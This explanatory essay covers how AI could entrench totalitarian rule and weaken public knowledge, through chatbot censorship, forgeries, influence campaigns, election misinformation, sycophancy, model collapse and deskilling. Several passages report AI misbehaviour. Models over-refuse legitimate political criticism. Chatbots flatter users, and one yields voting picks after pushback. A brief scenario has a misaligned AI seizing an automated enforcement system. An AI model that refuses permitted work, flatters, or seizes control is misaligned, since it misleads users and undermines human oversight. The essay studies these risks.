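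Foreign models sometimes refuse to criticise repressive rulers, too. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), Meta's independent Oversight Board, using connections from Australia, asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14 per cent of requests about freer ones. The Board could not determine why. Osmonbekov (2026), in a *Fortune* article on this study and the one in *Nature*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and none of the five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests, so developers can evidently avoid the problem.

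They can also filter their models' training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers screened Russian-language data for state propaganda. The paper cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a Russian network in about a third of their responses.

These findings matter to Caplan's argument because foreign chatbots could be a source of outside examples. At present their answers are slightly slanted, but a user can often correct for this by asking in another language. Neither the *Nature* study nor the Oversight Board's study found evidence that Beijing had deliberately manipulated the American models. The slant would matter far more if one government controlled every model people could reach.

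### What could still bring such a regime down

Rulers who suppress information may stop receiving it themselves. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Caplan argues that such blunders are typical because reporting bad news comes too close to disloyalty. Automated censorship could make this worse. Governments learn about corrupt officials and failing policies from criticism, but the Chinese models in the refusal experiments turned down 42 per cent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the four models to tell such criticism from organising, three did so correctly about 95 per cent of the time, so the models refused more than they needed to.

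A ruler could hide complaints from the public and still read them himself. When people tell a chatbot about their troubles, whoever keeps the records can read what they said, even if the chatbot refuses to help. But this works only while people speak honestly, and surveillance that frightens them into silence also gives the ruler worse information. Caplan adds that totalitarian states can be very effective once they take a problem seriously, as Stalin did with nuclear weapons. Even if poor information did end a worldwide regime, humanity might die with it, for example if the regime overlooked an engineered pandemic.

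Rival states are a stronger safeguard. Bostrom's 2006 paper *What is a Singleton?* suggested that a country with a breakthrough in a field such as AI might use it to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan thought this highly implausible, because modern communications would stop anyone from keeping such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. He worried more that countries would unite gradually and peacefully, as in the European Union, and that the resulting world government would later turn totalitarian. Fear of a shared danger might lead them to unite. 80,000 Hours thinks some increase in global cooperation is probably worth this risk, because it would help prevent other catastrophes.

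Rival states protect people less if they are all totalitarian. Caplan takes this scenario from George Orwell's *1984*, in which three totalitarian states fight forever and officials in each see no better example abroad. Exports could help spread totalitarian methods, and Ryan and colleagues describe China as already the largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology. Still, the more independent countries there are, the more likely it is that one will liberalise and make the others look bad.

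Information also gets past censors. Photocopiers and fax machines helped people behind the Iron Curtain learn about the outside world and organise, and Ord names encrypted messages as a modern equivalent. He thinks the balance between control and rebellion might hold, but sees a credible chance that it will shift towards control. A regime does not have to block everything, because small obstacles deter most people from looking for banned information. Censors work hardest to stop the few who do find it from telling others.

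Finally, automated enforcement could fail all at once. A faulty update or a foreign attack might disable a single system that does the work of thousands of police officers, who would be unlikely to all stop work in the same hour. An engineer with the right access might also seize the system. A ruler could guard against this with several independent systems and human supervisors, but then he would again depend on people who might betray him. The ruler's loss of the system would not necessarily free the population, because an engineer or a misaligned AI that took it over intact would become the new ruler.

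### How long is permanent?

To see how much these weaknesses matter, suppose a regime has the same chance *p* of ending each year, however old it is. Its chance of lasting *n* years is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance of ending each year | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | about 2 in a billion | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | about 1 in 22,000 |
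| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

History gives a very rough starting estimate of how often totalitarian rule ends. Stalin's death ended the harshest period of Soviet rule after 36 years, Mao's death did the same in China after 27, and Nazi rule lasted 12. That is three endings in 75 years, or 4 per cent a year. Adding North Korea's 78 years without an ending lowers the rate to about 2 per cent.

To cut the regime's yearly risk of falling from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, AI would have to remove 95 per cent of that risk, including the risk from succession, coups, foreign armies and the regime's own mistakes. The regime would then probably survive for a century, which would be terrible for everyone who lived under it, but it would still be more likely than not to fall within a thousand years. The evidence on censorship and chatbots falls far short of showing that AI could make a regime permanent,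 which is a much stronger claim than that AI could make one very hard to overthrow.

Very long survival is more likely than the table suggests, because nobody knows the regime's true yearly risk of ending and averaging the possible values is misleading. Someone who thinks 2 per cent and 0.1 per cent equally likely should give the regime about an 18 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, nearly all of it from the lower figure. Using the average risk of 1.05 per cent would give only 0.003 per cent.

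A regime's yearly risk of ending may also fall as it ages, for instance because it has eliminated its rivals. Any fixed risk, however small, ends every regime eventually. But if the risk started at 0.1 per cent a year and halved every century, the regime would have about an 82 per cent chance of never ending. If it started at 2 per cent, the chance would be about 2 per cent. Anyone who argues that a tyranny could be permanent therefore has to explain why the risk would keep falling. Caplan's suggestion that a world state could safely stagnate is one possible reason, but changes in the climate, new diseases and the ruler's ageing machinery would continue to threaten such a state.

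Caplan put the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more at 5 per cent, though he acknowledged that this involved guesswork. 80,000 Hours considers the risk much lower because most long-lasting tyrannies would not be truly perpetual, but Caplan's estimate required a tyranny to last only a thousand years. His conditional estimates are more informative than the 5 per cent. He would raise his figure to 10 per cent if genetic screening for personality became cheap and accurate and governments heavily regulated it, and lower it to 3 per cent if parents were free to use such screening as they liked. He would lower it to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raise it to 25 per cent if only one country remained.

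## How could AI damage a society's ability to tell what is true?

Censorship takes sustained effort, but epistemic degradation could happen without anyone directing it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes it as a "systemic" risk, meaning one that comes from how a whole society uses AI and does not require any single system to behave badly.

Writers have proposed at least six ways this could happen. Researchers have mostly measured individual people or individual answers, so claims about whole societies are inferences. These inferences may overstate the damage, because courts, newspapers and laboratories catch mistakes that most people would miss on their own. They may also understate it, because the same institutions can pass one mistake on to everybody.

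### Forgeries that cost less to make than to check

A convincing fake photograph or news report used to take skill and time to make. An AI system can now produce one in seconds, while a person who wants to check it may still have to phone a ministry or hunt for the original picture. If forgers produce more than checkers can handle, a growing share of false claims goes uncorrected. A team that can check 10 claims a day misses half of them if 20 appear and 95 per cent if 200 appear.

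Fact-checkers are seeing more AI fakes. *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) reports that Full Fact, a British charity, suspected AI in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025. A year later, false AI-generated material made up nearly a quarter of what the charity checked, according to its report *What's the harm?* (2026). Full Fact did not try to measure the earlier rise rigorously. It also chooses what to check, so AI fakes could be a much smaller share of what people read.

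Two covert campaigns give a better idea of how far such material travels. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts behind them, then named the campaigns Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines in its October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

Dark Clark was a Russian operation that aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators controlled a research institute whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact checks and official denials. A TikTok video falsely claimed that Ecuador's government was recruiting its citizens to fight for Ukraine, according to a Taiwanese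 news report, *OpenAI 揭發俄羅斯伊朗假記者 AI 虛假身分滲透西方媒體* (何, 2026). OpenAI rated the campaign's impact 5 out of 6, and *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that it was the first OpenAI had disrupted at that level.

The people behind Bogus Bylines, who appeared to be in Iran, posed as seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States. About a dozen real publications, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, ran or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated this campaign 4.

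The comments were the easiest part of the Iranian campaign to produce and the least successful. The articles reached readers because real editors accepted them. Dark Clark also relied on real people for its credibility, since much of what the institute published was original research by its unwitting staff. Its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. OpenAI concluded that both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier. But OpenAI can see only the activity on its own products, and nobody measured whether the campaigns changed anyone's mind.

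Misleading use of genuine information may be a bigger problem than forgery. Full Fact found that it is more common than fabrication, according to Gulf Today (2026). Putting a false caption on a real photograph is free and doesn't require AI. People's attention is also limited, as Mercier argued about propaganda, so ten times as many fakes will not necessarily reach ten times as many readers.

### The liar's dividend

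Forgeries can do damage without fooling anyone. Once people know that recordings might be fake, a politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as a forgery. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend.

When convincing forgeries become more common, even sensible people have good reason to trust genuine recordings less, and this helps the guilty. Suppose people think it equally likely that a minister takes bribes and that he doesn't. If he does, there is a 20 per cent chance that a genuine recording will come out. If he doesn't, there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will forge a convincing one. When a recording appears, people should be about 95 per cent sure that he is guilty. If better tools raise the chance of a forgery from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, the same recording should leave them only about 67 per cent sure.

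*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested whether politicians can regain support by falsely denying a scandal. More than 15,000 American adults learned about real political scandals, and some then read a hypothetical statement in which the politician called the story fake. These denials won back some support, more than an apology or silence did. They worked against written reports but largely failed against video, and they did not reduce people's general trust in the media. Video may offer less protection now, because the experiments took place before AI could produce convincing footage cheaply.

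For a society to stop accepting evidence, the excuse that a real recording is fake would have to keep working after dozens of politicians had used it, and voters may learn to discount it. Courts and journalists can also ask where a recording came from and who else was in the room. Gulf Today reports that 48 per cent of the British public say political misinformation has affected their trust in institutions, but this figure is self-reported and covers misinformation of every kind, most of which is unrelated to the excuse.

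### Errors from trusted chatbots

People who no longer trust what they find online may ask a chatbot instead. If it gives a wrong answer fluently, they have little reason to check it, and because millions of people use the same few chatbots, the same mistake can reach many of them. A Pew Research Center survey found that about half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42 per cent of those users search for information with them (cited in McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*).

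The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a good test of AI products' accuracy, because the correct answers about how to vote are public and a wrong one can keep someone from voting. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, examined seven AI products. In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. In 5.9 per cent, the error could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

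Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers collected part of the data through a programming interface instead of the website. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that the researchers had compared answers from the two and found them similar.

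Chatbots' error rates depend heavily on what researchers ask and what they count. In June, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six models about voting in ten states (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). In English, 12 per cent of answers were outdated or inaccurate, and another 16 per cent were correct but left out something a voter might need. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89 per cent of the time. Meta's Muse Spark did so 61 per cent of the time and twice gave the wrong election date. Across all six models, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71 per cent in English to 55 per cent in Spanish. The researchers chose these states because they had recent changes or disputes, so the figures probably overstate the problem nationally. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that another study,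 by Forum AI, found at least one factual error in nearly 36 per cent of answers about elections.

Chatbots did worse on harder tasks. For the *Washington Post* article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six chatbots for guides for addresses in every American county. The guides named no congressional district 48 per cent of the time, and 22 per cent of those that named one got it wrong, so about 11 per cent of all the guides gave voters the wrong district.

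Chatbots also gave voting advice after first refusing. Reporters at NPR posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter in New York. All five chatbots they tested at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, often with a remark that the user was in a hurry, four produced lists of candidates for the liberal and the conservative, but none did for the independent. Such requests may be rare. Anthropic said that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01 per cent of American conversations with Claude during one week in September.

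Some errors are guesses that a model makes when it lacks the information to answer correctly. The testing company Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures what share it answered wrongly rather than declining to answer. This share varied widely among the leading models in the company's autumn 2026 tests.

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, rather than among all questions. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. A model with a rate of 60 per cent would answer 24 of the other 40 wrongly and admit ignorance on the rest, while a model with a rate of 5 per cent would answer only two wrongly. A model with a low rate on this test may still do badly on questions about voting. The differences between models suggest that developers can greatly reduce guessing if they want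 to.

How much AI chatbots damage people's ability to tell what is true depends partly on what people would have used instead. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The researchers turned 15 recent falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia into 30 questions. Six chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time, and they left falsehoods unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the search engines. Yamil Velez, who led the experiment on stealth persuasion, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search, but that AI tools were becoming more accurate.

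None of these studies followed actual voters, so nobody knows how many missed a deadline because of a chatbot. Each party would lose some votes to random errors, so the effects on the final result would partly cancel out, unlike those of errors that favored one party.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

A chatbot can also leave people worse informed by telling them they are right. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. A model trained this way may learn to flatter its users, who then become more confident and see less reason to ask anyone else.

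*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than humans did. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers higher and were more willing to use the model again, so a company that reduces flattery may lose customers. The AI advisers that Maier and colleagues studied were similarly agreeable.

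If everyone had such an adviser, political opponents might grow more certain of their views and find it harder to agree even on basic facts. No experiment has shown this happening to a society, and there is some evidence against it. De la Fuente and colleagues also asked their six models leading questions based on false or misleading claims, such as claims about tampering with voter rolls. In English, no model affirmed the claims more than 4 per cent of the time. Models may be more likely to flatter people about private quarrels than about public facts that anyone can look up.

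But the researchers asked each question only once, and a real user who believes the claim might argue back until the model gives in. Users notice crude flattery but might not complain about milder forms. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model flatter users so heavily.

### Similar answers and recycled text

Even accurate chatbots could weaken a society's ability to correct itself if everyone consulted the same one. Suppose five newspapers are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority will be right about 94 per cent of the time. If all five instead rely on one equally accurate AI system, the majority will be right only 80 per cent of the time, and no paper will warn readers when the system is wrong.

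Doshi and Hauser (2024) report in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* that readers judged short stories more creative when the writers had received ideas from AI. But those stories also resembled one another more. An experiment on stories cannot settle whether AI also makes people's beliefs about the world more alike.

AI systems also learn from text that other AI systems produced. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) tested what happens when each generation of a model is trained on the output of the one before. Rare material disappeared first, and eventually the output became nonsense. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping human text in the training data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that performance did not collapse when AI-generated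 text was added to the original data instead of replacing it.

Errors can spread faster when a chatbot searches the web, because it can repeat them without being retrained. ChatGPT put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district, citing a website that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner told Schaul and Duncan that he was "just a guy with a laptop" and was surprised that ChatGPT had cited him. A careful voter who followed the citation would have found the same answer on the website and might have mistaken it for independent confirmation.

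Such loops could become more common. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 9 per cent of newly published American news articles are at least partly AI-generated. Political campaigns and covert influence operations are also writing material specifically for chatbots to repeat. This will be easiest on obscure subjects, since the political scientist Morgan Wack has found that AI tools make more mistakes where there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

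For now, though, the chatbots do not all give the same answers. On the same questions about voting, the best model gave accurate and complete answers 28 percentage points more often than the worst. Newspapers have also relied on the same few wire agencies for over a century, and this left most readers better informed.

### Losing the habit and skill of checking

People could catch many of these errors if they checked. But checking takes effort, and people have little reason to do it when a tool is usually right. They may first lose the habit of checking and later forget how.

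*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 319 people who use AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. The survey relied on self-reports and cannot show whether the confidence or the lack of scrutiny came first.

Evidence from medicine is more direct. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the drop. Spotting a growth is also a different skill from judging whether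 a news story is true.

Grey and Segerie use "enfeeblement" to describe a society that has come to depend on AI for thinking its members once did themselves. Dependence is not a problem in itself, because nobody can verify most of what they believe. Marchal and colleagues point out that everyone already depends on scientists, journalists and other experts. A society can manage well if most people never check a medical claim, as long as enough doctors can.

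The colonoscopy result is more troubling than the survey of office workers because the danger is greater if experts lose the skill too. Junior staff who never practise a task without AI may not be able to tell when the AI is wrong once they are senior. But people might also learn new ways of checking. Mike Caulfield, a specialist in digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that a chatbot usually gives a better answer if the user asks it to look at the evidence again.

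### When AI systems produce the knowledge

In all these cases, an AI system passes on or distorts knowledge that people could in principle have found elsewhere. Marchal and colleagues at Google consider what happens when AI produces much of the knowledge itself. They define an "epistemic AI agent" as a system that can pursue goals such as discovery or explanation without sustained human input, and that actively shapes what others know. They leave aside whether such a system truly has beliefs, because its effects on people are the same either way.

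Marchal and colleagues expect AI systems to run experiments, report news, teach, and reorganise archives. An AI archivist, for instance, could affect what future generations know by deciding which records remain easy to find, even without falsifying any. They also warn of "cognitive deskilling" and of "epistemic drift" if these systems are poorly matched to human standards of knowledge.

AI could make existing problems worse by making human review of its work obsolete, manipulating individuals, and speeding up innovation until societies struggle to adapt. Human review could become obsolete because of the volume of AI's work as well as its difficulty. If AI scientists wrote a thousand papers for every one that humans could review, other AI systems would have to review nearly all of them, and faults shared by the AI writers and reviewers could go unnoticed.

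The paper therefore calls for systems that are demonstrably competent, make claims others can test and refute, and behave as a conscientious researcher would. It offers a forecast and a set of standards but does not measure harm. It also describes large benefits, such as teaching that adapts to each student, and its whole forecast depends on how much autonomy people give these systems.

### Change too fast to follow

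In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask what would happen if AI compressed a century of progress into a decade. They compare humanity to a medieval king who must suddenly master nuclear weapons while also learning that he is descended from apes. They still expect AI to improve people's reasoning on balance, partly through better fact-checking and forecasting.

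Some writers fear what they call epistemic collapse, in which people lose any shared way of deciding what is true. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Very capable AI overturns many of people's basic beliefs within a few years.
2. People cannot follow the evidence themselves, so they have to decide whom to trust.
3. A source earns trust through a long record of being right, and there is no time to build one.
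4. Some people therefore accept whatever AI tells them, others reject all of it, and the two groups no longer agree on what counts as evidence.

This differs from the six mechanisms because it can happen without any falsehood. Even if every AI-made discovery were true, people might be unable to tell the discoveries from manipulation. Better fact-checking would not help much, because it works only among people who broadly agree on what would settle a question.

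The argument is speculative, and its third step is the weakest. Rapid change would also test predictions sooner, so an AI system that forecast events correctly could build up a record in months. And people can see that a discovery works without understanding it, just as most airline passengers can see that an aircraft stays up but could not explain why.

That reassurance covers only claims with visible results. People can soon see whether a new vaccine prevents disease, but they have no such test for claims about which beings are conscious or what a new technology will do in fifty years. They would have to act on those claims while still disagreeing about whom to believe.

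## Could worse public knowledge lead to extinction or permanent collapse?

People have lived with rumours, superstition and partisan newspapers for centuries, so a society that disagrees about whom to believe can survive for a long time. Poor public knowledge could cause an existential catastrophe only by making some other danger worse, or by combining with other harms until civilisation collapsed for good. Some writers also describe a slower decline in which people lose their influence over society and never get it back.

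### From social media feeds to global dangers

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace how bad information could make other dangers worse. They begin with the AI that chooses what people see on social media and in search results. It tends to favour material that makes people angry or afraid. Users may then become more polarised and easier to mislead, which could raise existential risk in several ways:

- In a pandemic, people who believe falsehoods about the disease may refuse vaccines, masks or quarantine.
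- On climate change, voters and politicians who cannot agree about the danger will struggle to agree on a response.
- On any serious threat, polarised voters may elect representatives who refuse to compromise, so legislatures pass fewer of the laws they need.

The argument applies less clearly to nuclear war. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mention it among the dangers that the public's collective behaviour can affect. But their diagram of causes shows no direct link from social media to nuclear weapons, only one from rivalry between states, such as an AI arms race that turns into a military conflict.

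They offer all this as a hypothesis. They mostly leave out AI's benefits and don't estimate the size of any effect. As a crude guide to importance, they count how many of their six sources of existential risk each cause affects. Rivalry between states ranks highest, with five, though they call such comparisons speculative.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists made a similar argument in January 2026, when it set its Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) warns that AI could strengthen disinformation campaigns and undermine the "fact-based public discussions" needed to deal with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. A companion page, *Disruptive technologies* (2026), calls this distortion of information an important obstacle to addressing these threats.

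The Clock's setting is the judgement of a board of experts, not a measurement. The board also cited a nuclear arms race, record carbon dioxide levels and the possible creation of "mirror" bacteria that could evade normal biological defences. The move from 89 seconds to 85 therefore does not show how much weight the board gave to information. None of the four remedies in the main statement deals with information, although the companion page calls for better governance of AI and social media.

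### What COVID-19 revealed

The best evidence for any of these links comes from COVID-19, because a pandemic tests whether millions of people will act on public health advice.

Misinformation seems to change what people believe much more than what they do. Van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research for the American Psychological Association in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*. They found very large effects on beliefs, modest effects on attitudes and small effects on intentions. Few studies measured real behaviour. In one randomised trial, five social media posts containing falsehoods about a COVID-19 vaccine made people in Britain and the United States slightly less likely to say they would "definitely" accept one. A study of 166 countries found that a one-point rise on a five-point scale of foreign disinformation was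 associated with a drop of 2 percentage points in the average vaccination rate. Behaviour may also influence belief, since what people did during the pandemic predicted whether they later believed conspiracy theories about it.

Small effects can add up when enough people see the material. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* describes a study in which researchers at MIT and the University of Pennsylvania tested headlines from 130 stories on thousands of people. They used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links on about 233 million American Facebook users in early 2021. They estimated that posts flagged as false by fact-checkers lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points per user, while unflagged stories suggesting the vaccine was harmful lowered it by 2.28 points.

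The flagged posts were more persuasive to people who saw them, but few did. More than 50 million users saw one *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. The headline was accurate, although nobody had shown that the vaccine killed him. If vaccinations had fallen as much as intentions did, about 5.3 million fewer people would have been vaccinated (2.28 per cent of 233 million users). The true number could be much lower, since people don't always do what they tell a survey. Still, the study suggests that a society could catch nearly every outright lie and remain badly misinformed.

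Trust may matter more than any particular falsehood. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a study of 177 countries, found no association between countries' official preparedness scores and their infection rates, but higher trust was associated with lower rates. If the association is causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level might have prevented 12.9 per cent of infections (interval 5.7 to 17.8), and raising trust in other people to at least Denmark's level might have prevented 40.3 per cent (interval 24.3 to 51.4). A study of American states, *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs*, also concluded that trust in other people played an "outsized role".

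These figures are weak evidence about misinformation. Countries with high trust differ from others in many ways, and the 177-country study also linked corruption to higher infection rates. People in a corrupt country may distrust their government because they are well informed about it. *Digital health misinformation in Southeast Asia*, a research review, cautions that observational studies in the region do not isolate misinformation as the cause of people's health decisions.

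A disease capable of ending humanity would also have to kill a far larger share of the people it infected than COVID-19 did. People would probably take it more seriously, and few would still call it a hoax after their neighbours had died. But each mistake would kill more people and leave less time to correct it, so a rumour that lasted a month could do more harm than one that lasted a year during COVID-19.

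Much of the work to prevent such a pandemic also happens out of public view, in laboratories and ministries. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen repeat Ord's example of the Biological Weapons Convention, which had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Disinformation probably does not explain the small budget, because few voters have heard of the convention.

### Climate change allows time for correction

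False information about climate change has a long history, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out that those who did the most damage often spread it. It probably delayed action, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of cost and lobbying, because a government can understand the science and still refuse to raise fuel prices. The Doomsday Clock statement criticises the three most recent UN climate summits for not emphasising the phase-out of fossil fuels, although the delegates were presumably familiar with the science.

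Warming also builds up over decades, which gives societies many chances to notice a mistake, though they can't easily remove the carbon dioxide they have already released. If Ord is right that climate change poses only a small existential risk directly, bad information would add little even if it doubled that risk, since doubling a risk of 0.1 per cent adds only a tenth of a percentage point.

### Nuclear decisions depend on a few officials

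Public knowledge matters least in the final minutes before a nuclear war. The president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024). Military leaders can advise the president but must then carry out the order, and Congress cannot overrule it. One false belief held by the president could therefore be enough to cause a launch, whereas millions of other Americans could believe a false story about Russia without making one more likely.

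In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided the alarm was false. Erin Dumbacher recalls the case in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025). According to Detector Media's summary, *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat*, she worries that automated warning systems and convincing forgeries could together lead officials into a fatal mistake at such a moment.

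Lin has also moved towards this narrower argument. In an article excerpted as *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2026), he argues that AI-generated disinformation could exploit weaknesses in nuclear command and warning systems and influence officials' early assessments of a crisis. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), which published the article, he gives three hypothetical scenarios. The Bulletin pairs them with a real case that Polina Sinovets has studied. In October 2022, Russia spread a false story about a "dirty bomb", a weapon that scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Sinovets argues that the campaign risked war between Russia and NATO, though none followed.

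Officials can check a story against satellites, radar and intelligence reports that the public never sees. A forged video cannot make missiles appear on radar, but it might make officials more willing to believe a false radar warning. The Bulletin's page on disruptive technologies raises another concern, that AI may become part of the systems that advise nuclear commanders. The head of US Strategic Command has said that a human will always make the final decision, but that person could still rely too heavily on a system nobody can inspect. This serious danger would exist even if the public were perfectly informed.

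The public influences nuclear risk more slowly. Voters help choose the leaders who will face a crisis, and they can support or oppose arms control for years beforehand. An angry population might also make it harder for a leader to back down. These effects are plausible but much less direct than the effect of vaccine refusal on a pandemic.

### How large is the multiplier?

An example with invented numbers illustrates what must be true for the indirect argument to hold. Suppose that over the next century the risk of an existential catastrophe is 1 per cent from pandemics, 0.4 per cent from nuclear war and 0.2 per cent from climate change. Adding these gives a total of 1.6 per cent, a slight overstatement because more than one could occur. If poor information raises each risk by a fifth, the total rises to 1.92 per cent.

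| Effect of poor information on each danger | Total risk | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 1.6% | 0 |
| 2 per cent more likely | 1.632% | 0.032 |
| A fifth more likely | 1.92% | 0.32 |
| Twice as likely | 3.2% | 1.6 |

An increase of 0.32 percentage points is an extra chance of about 1 in 310 that humanity loses its future, enough to justify a great deal of effort to prevent it. If the dangers become only 2 per cent more likely, the extra chance is about 1 in 3,100. The result depends heavily on the multiplier, which nobody has measured. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest adding numerical estimates to their diagram, but warn that this would be difficult and speculative.

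The studies of COVID-19 cannot provide the missing number, because preventing 12.9 per cent of infections does not necessarily reduce the risk of extinction by 12.9 per cent. Suppose that half of the existential risk from pandemics depends on whether the public cooperates, and that AI increases that part of the risk by a tenth. The risk from pandemics would then rise from 1 per cent to 1.05 per cent. The multiplier could also differ between dangers. If poor information made pandemics a fifth more likely to end in catastrophe but had no effect on war or climate change, the total risk would be 1.8 per cent.

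Estimates of today's pandemic risk already include the effects of today's misinformation, so adding those effects again would count the same harm twice. Only a further decline in public knowledge should raise the estimate. If AI improved public knowledge overall, the multiplier would be less than one and total risk would fall.

The choice of dangers also matters. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite Ord's estimate of a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI in the coming century. If public confusion kept governments from regulating AI sensibly and made that catastrophe a fifth more likely, this would add 2 percentage points, about six times as much as the other three dangers together. People who accept Ord's estimate should therefore worry most about what the public and its leaders believe about AI, though this part of the argument is much weaker for anyone who thinks his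 figure is far too high.

### Many small harms and a final shock

In the calculation, bad information makes a known danger more likely. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that a series of smaller disruptions caused by AI could together become an existential danger. Under her "accumulative" hypothesis, these disruptions weaken society's resilience until some event triggers a permanent collapse.

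She borrows from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another, and describes the process in stages:

1. A disturbance occurs somewhere, such as a software fault or corrupted data.
2. It spreads through connections between systems, as when the failure of one power station affects the rest of the grid.
3. The effects reinforce one another and grow.
4. The system reaches a threshold and changes abruptly, like a glass that shatters under increasing pressure.

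A forged report that a bank is about to fail could go through the same stages. Some customers withdraw their money, and others see the queues and do the same. Other banks stop lending to the bank. Eventually it fails, although it was sound when the report appeared. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis extends this pattern to economies, governments and armed forces across the world.

Her main illustration is a scenario set in 2040, in which AI manages much of daily life. Deepfakes and targeted propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Household devices are easy to hack, small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth.

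Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Because people have learned to distrust what they see and hear, governments struggle to restore order. AI systems begin to fail in hospitals and communication networks, countries turn inward, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh calls this a "perfect storm" because each crisis might be manageable on its own.

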